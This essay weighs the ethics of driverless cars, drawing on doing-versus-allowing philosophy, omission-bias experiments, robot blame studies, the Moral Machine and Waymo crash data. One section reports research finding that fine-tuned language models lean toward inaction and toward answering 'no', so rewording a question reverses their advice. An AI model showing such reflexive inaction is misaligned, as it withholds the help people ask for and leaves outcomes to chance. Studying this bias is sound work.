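An engineer who programs a car to stay in its lane decides that it won't swerve months before anyone is in danger. A case from Quinn suggests that she may still be doing harm. You are on a train taking you to rescue five people, and you see someone on the track. You could stop the train, but then you would be too late for the five. Quinn thinks that if you let the train run on, you kill the person on the track, because you control the train and want it to continue for the sake of the five.

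Woollard agrees that people can do harm through objects while sitting still, but she does not think that control and intention explain it. Suppose you see a log rolling towards your enemy. You could stop it with a stone, but you don't, because you want him to be hurt. You have both control and intention, yet you merely allow the harm. Now suppose your car skids towards a pedestrian and you are too frightened to swerve. You do not intend to hit her, but people would still say that you did her harm. Woollard thinks this is because we identify drivers with their cars, almost as if the car were part of the driver's body.

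There is no settled view on whether a driverless car should be identified with its manufacturer, owner or passenger, or treated as an agent in its own right. Woollard thinks there may be no correct answer until societies adopt a convention, as they have for ordinary cars, although some conventions would be better than others.

She rejects exempting driverless cars from the constraint against doing harm. Suppose such a car is taking a dying passenger to hospital along a narrow road, and a pedestrian is trapped in front of it. If the car stops, the passenger will die. A human driver may not run over the pedestrian to save the passenger, and it would be strange if the passenger could escape this rule by buying a car without a driver.

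If people identify the manufacturer with the car, the manufacturer cannot turn a killing into an omission by choosing "do not steer", because it still harms the two people in the lane when the car hits them. By contrast, an engineer who designs a care robot that cannot lift people out of water has only failed to provide help, because the robot does nothing to the person who drowns.

A manufacturer that discovers a fault after selling its cars, and does not correct it, seems to be somewhere between doing and allowing harm. Suppose someone put poison in a teapot this morning and can still warn the man who will drink from it this afternoon. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Nathan Hanna thinks she has to warn him even if she could save five strangers from drowning instead, so her silence would be worse than an ordinary failure to help. But she may not drive over an innocent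 person to deliver the warning, even if five people are about to drink the tea, so her silence is easier to justify than killing. A company that knows its software will hit people at a certain kind of junction seems to be in a similar position, because it made the cars and so is not a bystander.

Whether the designer is responsible for an omission is a separate question from how wrong the omission is. Harry Frankfurt's *An Alleged Asymmetry between Actions and Omissions* (1994) is about responsibility. Other philosophers had argued that people can be responsible for doing something they could not have avoided, but not for failing to do something they could not have done. Frankfurt denied that acts and omissions differ in this way. If an engineer decides not to send out a software fix, unaware that a broken server would have blocked it anyway, his paper bears on whether she can be responsible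 for leaving the cars unrepaired. It does not address whether leaving them unrepaired is less wrong than sabotaging them, so it is a mistake to cite it for or against the doctrine of doing and allowing.

### The regulator's omission

The legal scholars Cass Sunstein and Adrian Vermeule argued that a government can't rely on the distinction between acts and omissions, even if private people can. Their article, *Is Capital Punishment Morally Required?* (2005), responded to studies which claimed that each execution deters several murders. If the studies were right, they argued, a government that refused to execute murderers would be choosing a policy under which more innocent people died. They reasoned that a government, unlike a private person who stays uninvolved, always has some set of rules about what people may do to one another, and is responsible for choosing those rules over others that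 would have saved more lives.

Carol Steiker replied in *No, Capital Punishment Is Not Morally Required* (2005). She accepted that governments have special duties but denied that this makes an execution morally equivalent to a murder the state failed to deter. She argued that an execution is a purposeful killing and, if the punishment is unjustified, also a distinctive kind of injustice. She added that Sunstein and Vermeule's reasoning would commit them to other brutal punishments if those deterred enough crime. The economists John Donohue and Justin Wolfers disputed the factual premise, arguing that the evidence for deterrence was far too fragile to support the conclusion.

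Steiker's reply is persuasive about executions but does little to support a ban on driverless cars. A ministry that licenses the cars is not aiming at anyone's death or punishing anyone. The complaint about evidence does apply to the cars, since a government that licensed them to save lives would need good evidence that they would.

A critic of the bar does not need Sunstein and Vermeule's argument here. Whether a ministry licenses driverless cars or only human drivers, it allows companies or individuals to operate cars, knowing that some will kill people. Because the ministry only allows the deaths in both cases, the distinction between doing and allowing gives it no reason to prefer human drivers, even if the distinction is sound for governments.

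If anything, the ban looks worse. A government that took driverless cars away from their owners would be like Bob driving Victor's own car out of the boulder's path. A ban imposed before anyone has bought a driverless car is a less clear case, because it doesn't take away protection people already have. It is closer to Hanser's category of preventing people from being saved.

Monash University's *Safety assurance system for automated vehicles*, a more radical submission to an Australian regulator, holds that selling driverless cars is unethical until they are safer than human drivers. It argues that once they pose less risk to third parties, human driving should be illegal, because human drivers will then be "the moral equivalent of drunk robots".

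### How much worse would causing a death have to be?

A defender of the bar might accept that it costs lives but hold that deaths caused by machines should count for more. Suppose that a death somebody causes counts w times as much as a death he merely allows. If the machines would cause M deaths and the bar would allow N, the bar comes out ahead only if:

w × M > N

Suppose, with invented figures, that driverless cars would cause 40 deaths a year and that human drivers would cause 100 if driverless cars were barred. If every death counts equally, the bar is worse by 60 deaths. If causing a death is w times as bad as allowing one, the bar is better only if 40w is greater than 100, so w must exceed 2.5. The safer the cars are, the higher w must be. If they caused only ten deaths, w would have to exceed 10, while if they caused 80, it would have to exceed only 1.25.

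The sum also depends on whose conduct is in question, because the weight applies only to deaths that person or group causes:

| Whose conduct | With driverless cars | Under the bar | When the bar wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| A manufacturer, if it causes what its cars do | 40w | 100 | w above 2.5 |
| A regulator that merely allows what drivers do | 40 | 100 | Never |
| Everything on the road, whether human or machine | 40w | 100w | Never |

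Only the manufacturer can defend the bar on autonomous machines by arguing that causing harm is worse than allowing it. It could say that it will not kill 40 people, even to prevent other people from killing 100. That might be a decent reason for an engineer to quit, but it is not obviously a reason for the government to forbid everyone else to build the cars.

A weight of 2.5 is not absurd in itself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a case of Kamm's in which a trolley is heading for five people and a bystander could divert it towards five others. She clearly must not, which suggests that w is greater than one. But it is hard to settle on a figure. A majority of the philosophers whom Bourget and Chalmers surveyed thought a bystander may divert the trolley and kill one person to save five, which seems to require a w of no more than five. A majority also thought nobody may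 push a man off a bridge to save five, which seems to require a w of more than five, so no single weight fits both views. Kagan's objection applies here too. If the importance of causing harm varies with the circumstances, a weight derived from trolleys may not apply to traffic.

There is also some reason to doubt that deaths on the road should carry the extra weight. A person can waive Quinn's right against harm, since harming someone who wants to be harmed does not violate her authority over her body. If driverless cars lowered everybody's risk of dying, everybody would have a reason to agree to them in advance, including the 40 people whom they would kill. But having a reason to agree isn't the same as agreeing, and the benefits may not be spread so evenly. Suppose that of the 100 people human drivers kill, 80 are in cars and 20 are on foot, and that driverless cars would kill 15 in cars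 and 25 on foot. Even though total deaths would fall by 60, pedestrians could fairly complain that others were made safer by putting them in more danger.

Someone who believes in absolute rights would not do the sum, however large w was. If w were 1,000, a manufacturer could still justify causing 40 deaths to prevent 40,000 or more, but a believer in absolute rights denies that any number would be enough. Kamm (2024) describes such a right as a "side constraint", meaning that people may produce the greater good only in ways that respect it. They therefore cannot count violating it as one more harm in the total. Kamm adds that if the constraint on harming permits diverting the trolley, it is a challenge to say exactly what the constraint is.

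Defenders of the bar who believe in absolute rights face the same challenge with cars. If the right forbids imposing any risk of death, humans may not drive either. If it forbids only choosing a particular person and sacrificing her for others, it rules out software that steers onto the pavement at the bend, but not a car that stays in its lane, even if that car will kill people in accidents nobody chose.

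## How do people judge a machine that does nothing?

A company that makes its machines hold back in disputed cases may hope that people will forgive inaction more readily than action. People often do this with one another, a tendency called omission bias. In the classic demonstration, *Reluctance to vaccinate*, Ritov and Baron (1990) told 53 undergraduates about a disease that kills 10 out of every 10,000 children. A vaccine would prevent the disease completely, but its side effects would also kill some children. They asked the students how many deaths from side effects the government should accept in a compulsory vaccination programme.

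Any figure below ten means that fewer children die. Yet 23 per cent of the students would accept no deaths from the vaccine, 57 per cent chose a figure from one to eight, and only 9 per cent chose nine or ten. Cost doesn't explain this, since a fivefold rise in the vaccine's price made no difference. But when Ritov and Baron said that the vaccine would kill only children who would have died of the disease anyway, 47 per cent accepted nine deaths.

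The students may have had a respectable reason. In the original version, the programme kills children who would otherwise have lived, and someone who believes in strong rights against harm could refuse to sacrifice them to save a larger number of others. But that reason is much weaker when a parent decides for one child, because the same child faces both risks. In a second experiment, 28 students imagined having a one-year-old with a 10 in 10,000 chance of dying from flu. On average, they would accept a vaccine death rate of at most about 5.5 in 10,000, and they set a similar limit for a law covering all children. (Ritov and Baron excluded four students who had evidently misunderstood the task.) If the vaccine killed 7 in 10,000, a parent who kept to that limit would leave the child unvaccinated and at greater risk of dying.

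Ritov and Baron also asked the students to suppose that only 100 children in 10,000 were at any risk from the vaccine, and that no available test could identify them. The average limit for the student's own child fell to 4.35. In a third experiment, with 30 students, 18 became less willing to vaccinate when they heard of such a group and three became more willing. Hearing of a group at special risk from the flu had no systematic effect. Missing information therefore discouraged people only from vaccinating, even though leaving a child unvaccinated would not supply the information either.

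Moral disagreement may have a similar effect, though Ritov and Baron did not test it. They cite an argument that unease about missing information also explains how people react when experts give conflicting probabilities. If a dispute among ethicists feels like missing information, people may want a machine to wait even if nobody expects it to end.

In the fourth experiment, 40 students said how many children the flu would have to kill before they would vaccinate their own. The last column of the table shows the second figure divided by the first, which is the weight they put on a death from vaccinating compared with a death from not vaccinating.

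| Vaccine deaths per 100,000 | Flu deaths needed per 100,000 (average) | Implied weight |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2,584 | 258 |
| 100 | 4,316 | 43 |
| 1,000 | 10,693 | 11 |

A few students who would hardly ever vaccinate could have raised these averages a lot. Even so, the weights vary widely, and the limit of 5.5 in the second experiment implies a weight of less than two. A manufacturer that asked the public how much worse it is to cause a death than to allow one would get a different answer from each questionnaire.

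*Omission bias in vaccination decisions*, by Connolly and Reb, challenges the idea that reluctance to vaccinate is a case of omission bias. Ritov and Baron themselves write that most people in studies like theirs show no bias, and that a substantial minority is enough to influence policy. The claim that most people show no bias is hard to reconcile with their first experiment, in which so few students accepted the highest risk. They also mention earlier work in which people showed a bias towards acting when the person deciding was in a position of responsibility. That exception could matter a good deal for machines, because people usually build them to do a particular job.

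### A robot at the switch

*Sacrifice One For the Good of Many?* (Malle, Scheutz and colleagues, 2015) was the first study to compare how people judge humans and robots in the same dilemma. In two online experiments, a total of 316 people considered a runaway train that would kill four people unless an agent, either a human or a robot, diverted it, which would kill one person instead. Participants judged whether the agent's choice was permissible, whether it was wrong, and how much blame the agent deserved.

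Participants generally thought that the human was permitted to divert the train, but blamed him more for doing so than for doing nothing. They more strongly expected the robot to divert it, and they blamed the robot more than they blamed the human for doing nothing. Komatsu, Malle and Scheutz (2021) later compared participants in the United States and Japan, and again people blamed a robot more than a human for failing to sacrifice one person to save the rest.

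These results suggest that people excuse inaction less readily in a robot than in a person. They may make allowances for a man who cannot bring himself to kill someone, and see no reason to do so for a machine. Or they may think of the robot as on duty, in which case they might also be harsh towards a human signalman who stood and watched. The first explanation fits Woollard's defence of the permission to allow harm, which does not cover a robot.

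Blame does not reliably show which rule people want a machine to follow. *AI in the Sky* reports a military dilemma in which an agent had to decide whether to launch a missile. In one group, more than 80 per cent of participants said that it should, whether the agent was a human drone pilot or one of two artificial agents. Yet they blamed humans and machines differently for the same decisions. *AI in the Sky* suggests that this is because people less readily see a machine as part of a social structure that could justify what it does. A pilot can appeal to his place in a chain of command, for example, but that excuse is less natural for software.

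The train and missile scenarios also leave out the cases where holding back is easiest to defend. People who blame a robot that watches a train run into four people might well approve of a care robot that calls a nurse when a patient refuses food.

### Language models that prefer "no"

A language model can answer the same questions as the students. In *Large language models amplify human biases in moral decision-making*, Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) found that the models usually endorsed inaction in moral dilemmas, and more strongly than human participants did. They replicated the result in a study with 474 people and another with 491, which drew its dilemmas from everyday problems posted on Reddit.

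Most of the models also tended to answer "no", unlike people. A model with this bias answers "no" when asked whether a man should tell his sister a painful secret, and "no" again when asked whether he should keep it from her, so rewording the question reverses its advice. Cheung and colleagues compared models with and without fine-tuning, the additional training that turns a text predictor into a chat assistant, and concluded that this training probably causes both biases. If so, the biases come at least partly from companies' choices, not only from human writing.

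Lee, Song and colleagues (2026), in *OMIT the Action*, tested eight models on 218 dilemmas, compared with the 13 pairs that Cheung and colleagues had used. In one, a driver has hit a deer and badly injured it. A friend who knows how to kill it humanely will do so only if the driver tells him to, and the model must say whether the driver should. In a second version, the friend will kill the deer unless the driver stops him, and the model must say whether the driver should stop him. A model that answers no both times leaves the deer suffering in the first version and lets the friend kill it in the second. Lee and colleagues count this pair of answers as omission bias.

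The rate ranged from 6 per cent of dilemmas for Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash to 55 per cent for Gemma 3 12B, a much smaller Google model. The larger model had the lower rate in each of the three families tested at two sizes. Despite its low rate, Gemini 2.0 Flash was inconsistent. It recommended acting in both versions of 23 per cent of the dilemmas, more than any other model, so it would sometimes have the friend kill the deer and sometimes stop him.

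Lee and colleagues' results are relevant to moral disagreement because they chose dilemmas on which ethical views conflict. They had a language model answer each dilemma as a utilitarian, a deontologist, and adherents of three other ethical views. They kept a dilemma only if at least one of these simulated ethicists wanted the same outcome in both versions and another wanted the opposite outcome in both. The eight models showed omission bias about 30 per cent of the time on these dilemmas, compared with 12 per cent on a random sample of the rejected ones. Each of the eight, along with five additional frontier models, showed more omission bias on the contested dilemmas.

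Lee and colleagues also report that omission bias rose steadily with disagreement, but this is weaker evidence. They measured disagreement by counting the different pairs of answers that the simulated ethicists gave. Only two pairs are consistent, so if a dilemma drew three different pairs, at least one ethicist must have changed its preferred outcome between the versions. Any model might answer such dilemmas inconsistently, whether or not ethicists disagree about them.

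Their measure also cannot distinguish a preference for inaction from a tendency to answer "no", because "no" is the answer that leaves things alone in both versions of the deer story. In *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, Oh and Demberg (2025) showed that small changes in presentation can matter a great deal, even relabelling the options "(A)" and "(B)" instead of "Case 1" and "Case 2". They concluded that earlier findings about the moral judgments of language models cannot be upheld. Lee and colleagues' results also changed with the prompt when they tried to reduce the bias. Asking a model to state a moral principle before answering lowered the average rate, while asking it for a tentative answer and then an argument against that answer raised it.

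A habit of leaving things alone gives the decision to whoever arranged the situation. If a hospital's software will neither book nor cancel a disputed operation, the patient's treatment depends on whether someone had already booked it. A rule requiring software to leave things as they are whenever ethicists disagree would have the same effect, unless a human took over the decision.

### Would people turn against the machines?

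Some experiments on blame weakly support Susan Anderson's prediction of a backlash against machines that act on disputed questions. *Road Rage Against the Machine* (Chu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that people and language models share a bias towards blaming driverless cars. But in other experiments, people blamed a self-driving car less than a human driver for hitting a pedestrian.

In *Who's to Blame?*, Meier, Wylie and Laham ran three studies with 628 people, using stories about driving, medicine and military decisions. Participants blamed whichever agent had broken a norm, and it made no difference whether that agent was a human or a machine. If this holds outside the laboratory, a disputed choice may be less dangerous to a manufacturer than a plain failure, because when people are divided about what a car should do, many will not think it broke a norm.

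Susan Anderson later blamed the public's alarm on a death in Arizona, presumably that of Elaine Herzberg, whom a self-driving car killed in Tempe in 2018 as she walked her bicycle in the street. According to *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines* (LaCroix, 2022), the software apparently kept switching between classifying her as a vehicle, a person and some other object, and it did not account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. No ethicist thinks the car should have hit her, so keeping machines out of disputed cases would not have prevented her death or the alarm that followed.

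Anderson's remedy could provoke the reaction she feared. If people expect a robot to save the larger number and blame it for standing by, they may be angrier at a robot that stands by because ethicists disagree than at one that acts. Handing control to a human might reduce this anger. In their third study, Meier and colleagues found that the more participants blamed one agent, the less they blamed the other. A manufacturer might therefore escape some blame by passing control to a passenger just before a crash, though this would be unfair to a passenger who had no time to respond.

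None of this tests the prediction, because a person can blame a car for one crash and still ride in another the next morning. Surveys of general trust in driverless cars would not test it either, because people may distrust the cars for fear of faulty sensors or hackers. A proper test would compare how people treat machines after a disputed choice and after an ordinary malfunction, and check whether they also turn against uninvolved machines. Until somebody does that, the prediction is a weak reason for barring machines from acting under moral disagreement.

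### The Moral Machine

The largest attempt to find out what people want from driverless cars is the Moral Machine experiment, an online game in several languages. Players saw unavoidable crashes and chose between two outcomes. The game tested nine preferences, including whether people would rather spare passengers or pedestrians, legal crossers or jaywalkers, and whether they would rather the car stayed on course or swerved. It had collected nearly 40 million data points by 2018, when the computer scientist Edmond Awad and his colleagues published the results.

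Worldwide, players tended to spare humans over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. A car that always stays in its lane goes against these preferences whenever the larger group, or the child, is in the lane. People might still accept such a car because it is predictable, but the game presented each crash separately, so players did not have to consider predictability.

Takemoto (2024), in *The moral machine experiment on large language models*, put the dilemmas to several language models that are now old, including GPT-4 and Llama 2. Their answers were broadly similar to people's. They generally preferred saving humans over pets and more lives over fewer, but their preferences tended to be more extreme. A car controlled by such a model might apply a mild public preference as an almost fixed rule.

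LaCroix objects to using the game to validate machines. Awad said that its original purpose was only to describe people's preferences. But a month after the results appeared, he, two of his co-authors and other researchers published a proposal to automate ethical decisions by aggregating people's votes. LaCroix argues that if engineers check a car's choices against the game's results, they measure how closely the car agrees with the average respondent, not how ethical it is. The respondents are also not a fair sample of humanity, because people with easy internet access are over-represented, and answers to moral dilemmas vary widely between societies and over time.

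LaCroix's more general point is that philosophers use moral dilemmas to study intuitions rather than to test whether people know the right answer. They vary a case until people's intuitions change, then ask what explains the change. The conclusion typically explains why people who have certain intuitions have them, but doesn't show whether those intuitions are correct. LaCroix adds that a dilemma has no right answer by design. That goes too far, since a hard question can still have an answer, but his objection to the surveys doesn't depend on it, because most people may get the answer wrong even if there is one.

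Someone who thinks there are no objective moral facts might reply that social acceptance is the best standard available. LaCroix grants that the survey would then be the right tool, but complains that researchers often present opinions as facts about ethics. He worries that a company could advertise its car as ethical because it scored well on trolley problems.

A survey is better suited to Susan Anderson's purpose of getting people to accept the cars. It could show which rules people would tolerate and which would lead them to refuse the cars. If many lives depend on people accepting the cars, there is a moral reason to take the results seriously, even where the majority is wrong about the dilemma.

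Experiments also cannot show whether a preference for inaction is a mistake, because counting how many students share the intuition does not help either side. Ritov and Baron call the preference a bias on the basis of a separate argument. If you must either kill five people or let ten die, all drawn at random from the same population, then everyone in that population is twice as likely to die if you do nothing, so everyone would prefer you to act. Ritov and Baron say that opponents who appeal to intuition beg the question, because the two sides disagree about whether the intuition is correct. A defender of the doctrine of doing and allowing can answer that preferring something in advance is not the same as agreeing to it.

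## What is lost when driverless cars are kept off the road?

In 2020, Tolmeijer and colleagues predicted that driverless cars could prevent a large number of accidents. Waymo was just opening its driverless taxi service to the public in Phoenix that year. Its cars have since driven more than 270 million miles with nobody at the wheel, so we can now estimate how many more people human drivers would have hurt over the same distance.

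### RAND's forecast

The best-known estimate of what is lost by waiting comes from *The Enemy of Good*, a 2017 report by Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. At the time, developers had only small test fleets with trained drivers on board. The report compares two policies: letting people buy driverless cars as soon as the cars are 10 per cent safer than the average human driver, and making everyone wait until they are 75 or 90 per cent safer.

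Kalra and Groves (2017), in *RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)*, describe the model behind the comparison. Its user has to supply:

- how fast driving would grow if there were no driverless cars;
- how much safer other cars will become;
- when driverless cars arrive, and how far they spread;
- how much they change the amount people travel;
- how safe they are at first, and how safe they become;
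- whether cars already sold can receive improvements.

From these inputs the model estimates how many people would die on the road each year with driverless cars and without them. Kalra and Groves do not claim to predict any of the inputs. They examined 500 combinations, and RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) sets out two of them:

| | Early release | Waiting |
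|---|---|---|
| Cars go on sale | 2020 | 2040 |
| Safety at that point | 10% better than human drivers | Nearly perfect |
| Cars become about 90% safer | 2035 | By 2040 |
| Cars drive 80% of all miles | 2060 | 2070 |
| Lives saved by 2070 | 1.1 million | 580,000 |

Early release saved more lives in the long run in every scenario. It also saved more lives in the short run under "nearly all conditions", according to the report quoted in Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save “hundreds of thousands” of lives*.

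A simplified version of the model shows where the difference comes from. If the amount of driving stays the same, the lives that driverless cars save in a year are roughly:

deaths without them × their share of all miles × how much safer they are

About 37,000 people died on American roads in 2016. At that rate, cars that were 10 per cent safer and drove 5 per cent of the miles would save 185 lives a year. Cars that were 90 per cent safer and drove 80 per cent of the miles would save 26,640. Nearly all the benefit therefore comes decades after the first sale, when the cars are much safer and widely used.

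Suppose that deaths would otherwise stay at 37,000 a year, that the cars' share of driving rises in a straight line to 80 per cent and stays there, and that their safety improves just as steadily. Early release then saves about 780,000 people by 2070, and waiting saves about 400,000. Both figures are lower than RAND's, mainly because they leave out growth in travel, but their ratio is almost the same. Only about 50,000 of the 780,000 are saved in the first 15 years, while the cars are still improving. Early release saves more people mostly because people start buying the cars 20 years sooner.

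The loss therefore depends heavily on how long the wait would be. If developers could make the cars nearly perfect through testing alone and start selling them by 2035, waiting would save about 530,000 people by the same simplified calculation, and the gap would shrink by about a third. Kalra and Groves doubted that testing alone could achieve this, because the software improves as the cars encounter varied roads and weather, and small test fleets cover few miles.

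Nobody followed either policy, early sale or a long wait. People could not buy a driverless car in 2020. Instead, Waymo ran its own taxis in parts of a few cities and added more cities over the years, so Waymo could improve its software through experience on the road without millions of households owning an early version.

Kalra did not think the numbers were enough to decide the question. She warned that a backlash after one crash could halt the industry and lead to the most deaths of all, and she guessed that the right policy lay somewhere between the two. RAND discloses that her spouse was president of Nuro, a company developing driverless vehicles, and had been an engineer on Google's driverless car project, which became Waymo. It adds that neither he nor the companies influenced the report, which was peer reviewed.

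### The crash record

By the end of June 2026 Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. Waymo publishes how often they crash and compares this with an estimate for human drivers in the same places:

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Somebody reported an injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |
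| An airbag went off in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% |
| Somebody suffered a serious injury or died | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% |

These figures include crashes that were somebody else's fault, and injuries to people outside the Waymo car as well as inside it.

Waymo's researchers published an earlier comparison, covering 56.7 million miles, in the peer-reviewed journal *Traffic Injury Prevention*. They reported 79 per cent fewer injury crashes, according to Claims Journal's *Wyamos Are Way Safer Than Human Drivers, IIHS Finds* (2026). Waymo announced at the time that the reduction was 96 per cent for crashes at intersections and 92 per cent for crashes that injured pedestrians. The cars have since driven almost five times as far and the overall reduction has hardly changed, so the early result is unlikely to have been luck.

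The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that American insurers fund, made its own comparison and summarised it in *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). Its researchers began with the crash reports that Waymo, Cruise, Zoox and other companies sent to the federal road-safety regulator between 2021 and 2024. These reports include trivial incidents that no ordinary driver would report, such as a car scraping its underside on the way into a car park. The researchers therefore removed duplicates and incidents that were not real crashes, then judged which of the remaining 736 a reasonable person would have reported to the police. They counted every crash that set off an airbag, but excluded those in which somebody complained of pain and then left the scene. Only 22 per cent of the crashes met this standard, and 64 of those involved a Waymo car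 driving itself.

Waymo's cars drove about 50 million miles in that period, so this comes to 1.28 crashes per million miles, 68 per cent fewer than the 4.06 for human drivers, as Smart Cities Dive reports. With only 64 crashes, the true reduction could be anywhere between about 60 and 76 per cent, allowing for chance alone. For crashes that caused an injury, IIHS found a reduction of 81 per cent, very close to Waymo's own figure.

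A regulator needs both crash rates and investigations of particular crashes, because a fleet can be much safer than human drivers overall and still have a fault that nobody should tolerate. Crash rates are needed to judge whether human drivers would have hurt more people over the same distance. It takes an investigation, like Exponent's of the Cruise crash in San Francisco, to find out whether the software made a mistake that its makers should correct.

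### Which roads, drivers and cars?

In San Francisco, IIHS found only 35 per cent fewer crashes, while Waymo reports 90 per cent fewer injury crashes. The figures differ partly because IIHS counted every crash serious enough for a police report, whether or not anybody was hurt. Waymo's figure also depends on its estimate of the injury crash rate for human drivers, which ranges from 1.95 per million miles in Phoenix to 6.71 in San Francisco. Waymo's own rate varies much less, from 0.52 in Austin to 0.86 in Los Angeles. If human drivers in San Francisco had the Los Angeles rate of 2.49, Waymo's reduction in San Francisco would be 73 per cent instead of 90.

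San Francisco's figure is so high partly because Waymo gives more weight to human crashes in the districts where its own cars drive most, and dense districts have more crashes. This is reasonable, since it would be unfair to compare a downtown taxi with a suburban commuter. But Waymo cannot make every such adjustment. For example, crash rates are higher late at night, but the mileage data for human drivers do not include the time of day.

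The comparison also excludes freeways for both Waymo's cars and human drivers, although 22 per cent of human drivers' police-reported crashes happen there, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). The cities in Waymo's figures get little snow, and the cars keep to urban roads that the company has mapped in advance, according to Quartz (2026). A government deciding whether to license driverless cars for mountain roads in winter would learn little from this record.

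The human drivers in the comparison include people who are drunk, drowsy or distracted. That suits a ministry deciding whether to ban driverless cars, because those people will be driving if it does. But a careful, sober woman deciding whether to drive home or take a driverless taxi needs a different comparison, because her own risk is below average. Waymo compares its software with an alert, unimpaired driver in simulations, but it cannot compute a crash rate for such drivers because nobody knows how many miles people drive in that state.

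The age of the car evidently explains very little of Waymo's safety advantage, even though new cars brake better and protect people better than old ones. Waymo and the reinsurer Swiss Re studied 25 million miles of driving. Injury claims for Waymo's cars were 92 per cent lower than for human drivers in general, and 90 per cent lower than for people driving cars from 2018 to 2021.

A driverless taxi also spends some of its time with nobody inside to hurt, which could lower its injury count. Waymo answers that airbags go off whether or not anybody is in the car, and that crashes with airbags fell by 82 per cent, the same as crashes with injuries. This is a good answer, and the airbag figure also requires no assumption about how many injuries people fail to report.

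### From a crash rate to injuries avoided

By Waymo's figures, its cars had 0.67 crashes with an injury per million miles, and human drivers had 3.77. Over 271.3 million miles, Waymo's cars had about 182 such crashes. Human drivers would have had about 1,023 over the same distance on the same streets, or 841 more. In a post of September 2026, Waymo concluded that at least 841 people had escaped injury, assuming that each of the avoided crashes would have injured at least one person.

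The figure of 841 injury crashes avoided is much less certain than the post suggests when it calls the data "unequivocal". Chance is the smallest problem. The fleet had 182 injury crashes, but by chance it might have had anywhere from about 157 to 210, which would put the number avoided between 813 and 866.

The allowance for unreported crashes matters far more. The human figure comes from police records, and the regulator estimates that the police never hear of 32 per cent of injury crashes, so Waymo raises the human rate to make up for them. If it does this by dividing by 0.68, the police recorded about 2.56 injury crashes per million miles. Using that lower figure would reduce the number of injury crashes avoided to about 510. This is too harsh on Waymo, which has to report its minor injuries when most drivers do not. But Waymo concedes that the 32 per cent is a national estimate and may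 not fit these cities.

The calculation also assumes that each mile in a Waymo car replaced a mile that a human would have driven. Some passengers would otherwise have walked, taken the bus or stayed at home, and an empty taxi on its way to a charger may not be replacing anyone. Waymo says it could cause a net increase in crashes only by raising the total amount of driving by more than 80 per cent. That is the wrong sum. A driverless mile that replaces nothing adds 0.67 of a crash per million, while one that replaces a human mile removes 3.10. The cars therefore reduce injuries as long as more than about 18 per cent of their miles replace human driving. That is a low bar, but the size of the benefit depends a good deal on the true percentage:

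| Assumption | Injury crashes avoided over 271.3 million miles |
|---|---|
| Waymo's figures as they stand | 841 |
| The same, allowing for chance | 813 to 866 |
| No allowance for unreported crashes | About 510 |
| Only half the miles replaced human driving | About 330 |
| Both of the last two together | About 170 |

Even the last row shows a substantial benefit. But the table can't be used to estimate what would happen if every car in the country were driverless, because the human rate counts vehicles in crashes, and the average crash involves 1.8 vehicles. While the fleet is small, a Waymo car that stays out of a crash usually means one fewer crash. If all cars were driverless, the same method would count many crashes twice.

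### Why deaths are harder to count

RAND's forecast was about deaths, which are too rare for the crash record to confirm it yet. Americans drive about 3.2 trillion miles a year, so 37,000 deaths a year is roughly 1.2 per 100 million miles. That rate implies about three deaths over the whole distance Waymo's cars have driven. Cars twice as safe would average one or two, but could easily have four by chance, and a fleet no safer than human drivers might have none.

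Researchers would need about 1.4 billion miles of driving, five times Waymo's total, to distinguish a fleet that halves the death rate from one that leaves it unchanged with the usual 95 per cent confidence. Confirming an improvement of only 10 per cent would take about 30 billion miles. These estimates are rough because they use the national death rate, which includes deaths on freeways and country roads. The more permissive of the two policies that Kalra and Groves compared would admit cars once they caused 10 per cent fewer deaths, but a regulator could not tell from road data whether a car met that standard until a huge number of them were already in use. Kalra acknowledged in 2017 that nobody had an accepted way to measure a car's safety before it was in wide use.

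Serious injuries are common enough to help compare Waymo's cars with human drivers. Waymo counts them together with deaths, so that a car that killed people instead of injuring them would not look safe. Its cars had about three such crashes, where human drivers would have had about 58. If Waymo's cars were lucky and the true figure is nearer nine, the reduction is still about 85 per cent. The count could also rise because Waymo relies on police reports to classify these crashes and lists a case as unknown until it obtains one.

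Waymo has also reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, in simulation, with its software in place of each driver. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82 per cent when it replaced the driver who had to react. Speeding and drink-driving play a large part in fatal crashes, and the software does not speed or drink, so the cars probably save lives. But this is an inference from simulations and data on less serious injuries, and a fleet could avoid most common crashes and still cause deaths in rare situations.

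Waymo's 82 per cent reduction in injury crashes falls between the 75 and 90 per cent thresholds of RAND's stricter policy, which is better than one might have expected. Without the allowance for unreported crashes, the reduction would be 74 per cent, just short of the lower threshold. If injuries are a fair guide, someone who in 2017 wanted to keep driverless cars off the road until they were much safer now has less reason to object to these cars in these cities.

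### Could other measures save the same people?

A country can also reduce road deaths without driverless cars. Harkey (2025), in *As Vision Zero hopes fade, a 5-year goal can help us reset*, estimates that a national speed limit of 65 miles an hour would save 2,083 lives in the United States. (The article first gave 3,910, so such estimates need some caution too.) Preliminary figures put American road deaths in 2025 at their lowest since 2019, when driverless taxis still worked in only a few cities. The National Safety Council credits the improvement to public policy, safer road design and better technology. If a country can save lives by such familiar means, a critic may ask why it should allow driverless cars on its roads.

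Waymo replies that nobody has to choose between driverless cars and other safety measures. Private investors pay for the cars, and lower speed limits would make riding in one safer too. In *The Road to Zero*, Ecola, Popper and colleagues (2018) likewise expected that ending road deaths by 2050 would require a combination of policy, technology and a change in social norms.

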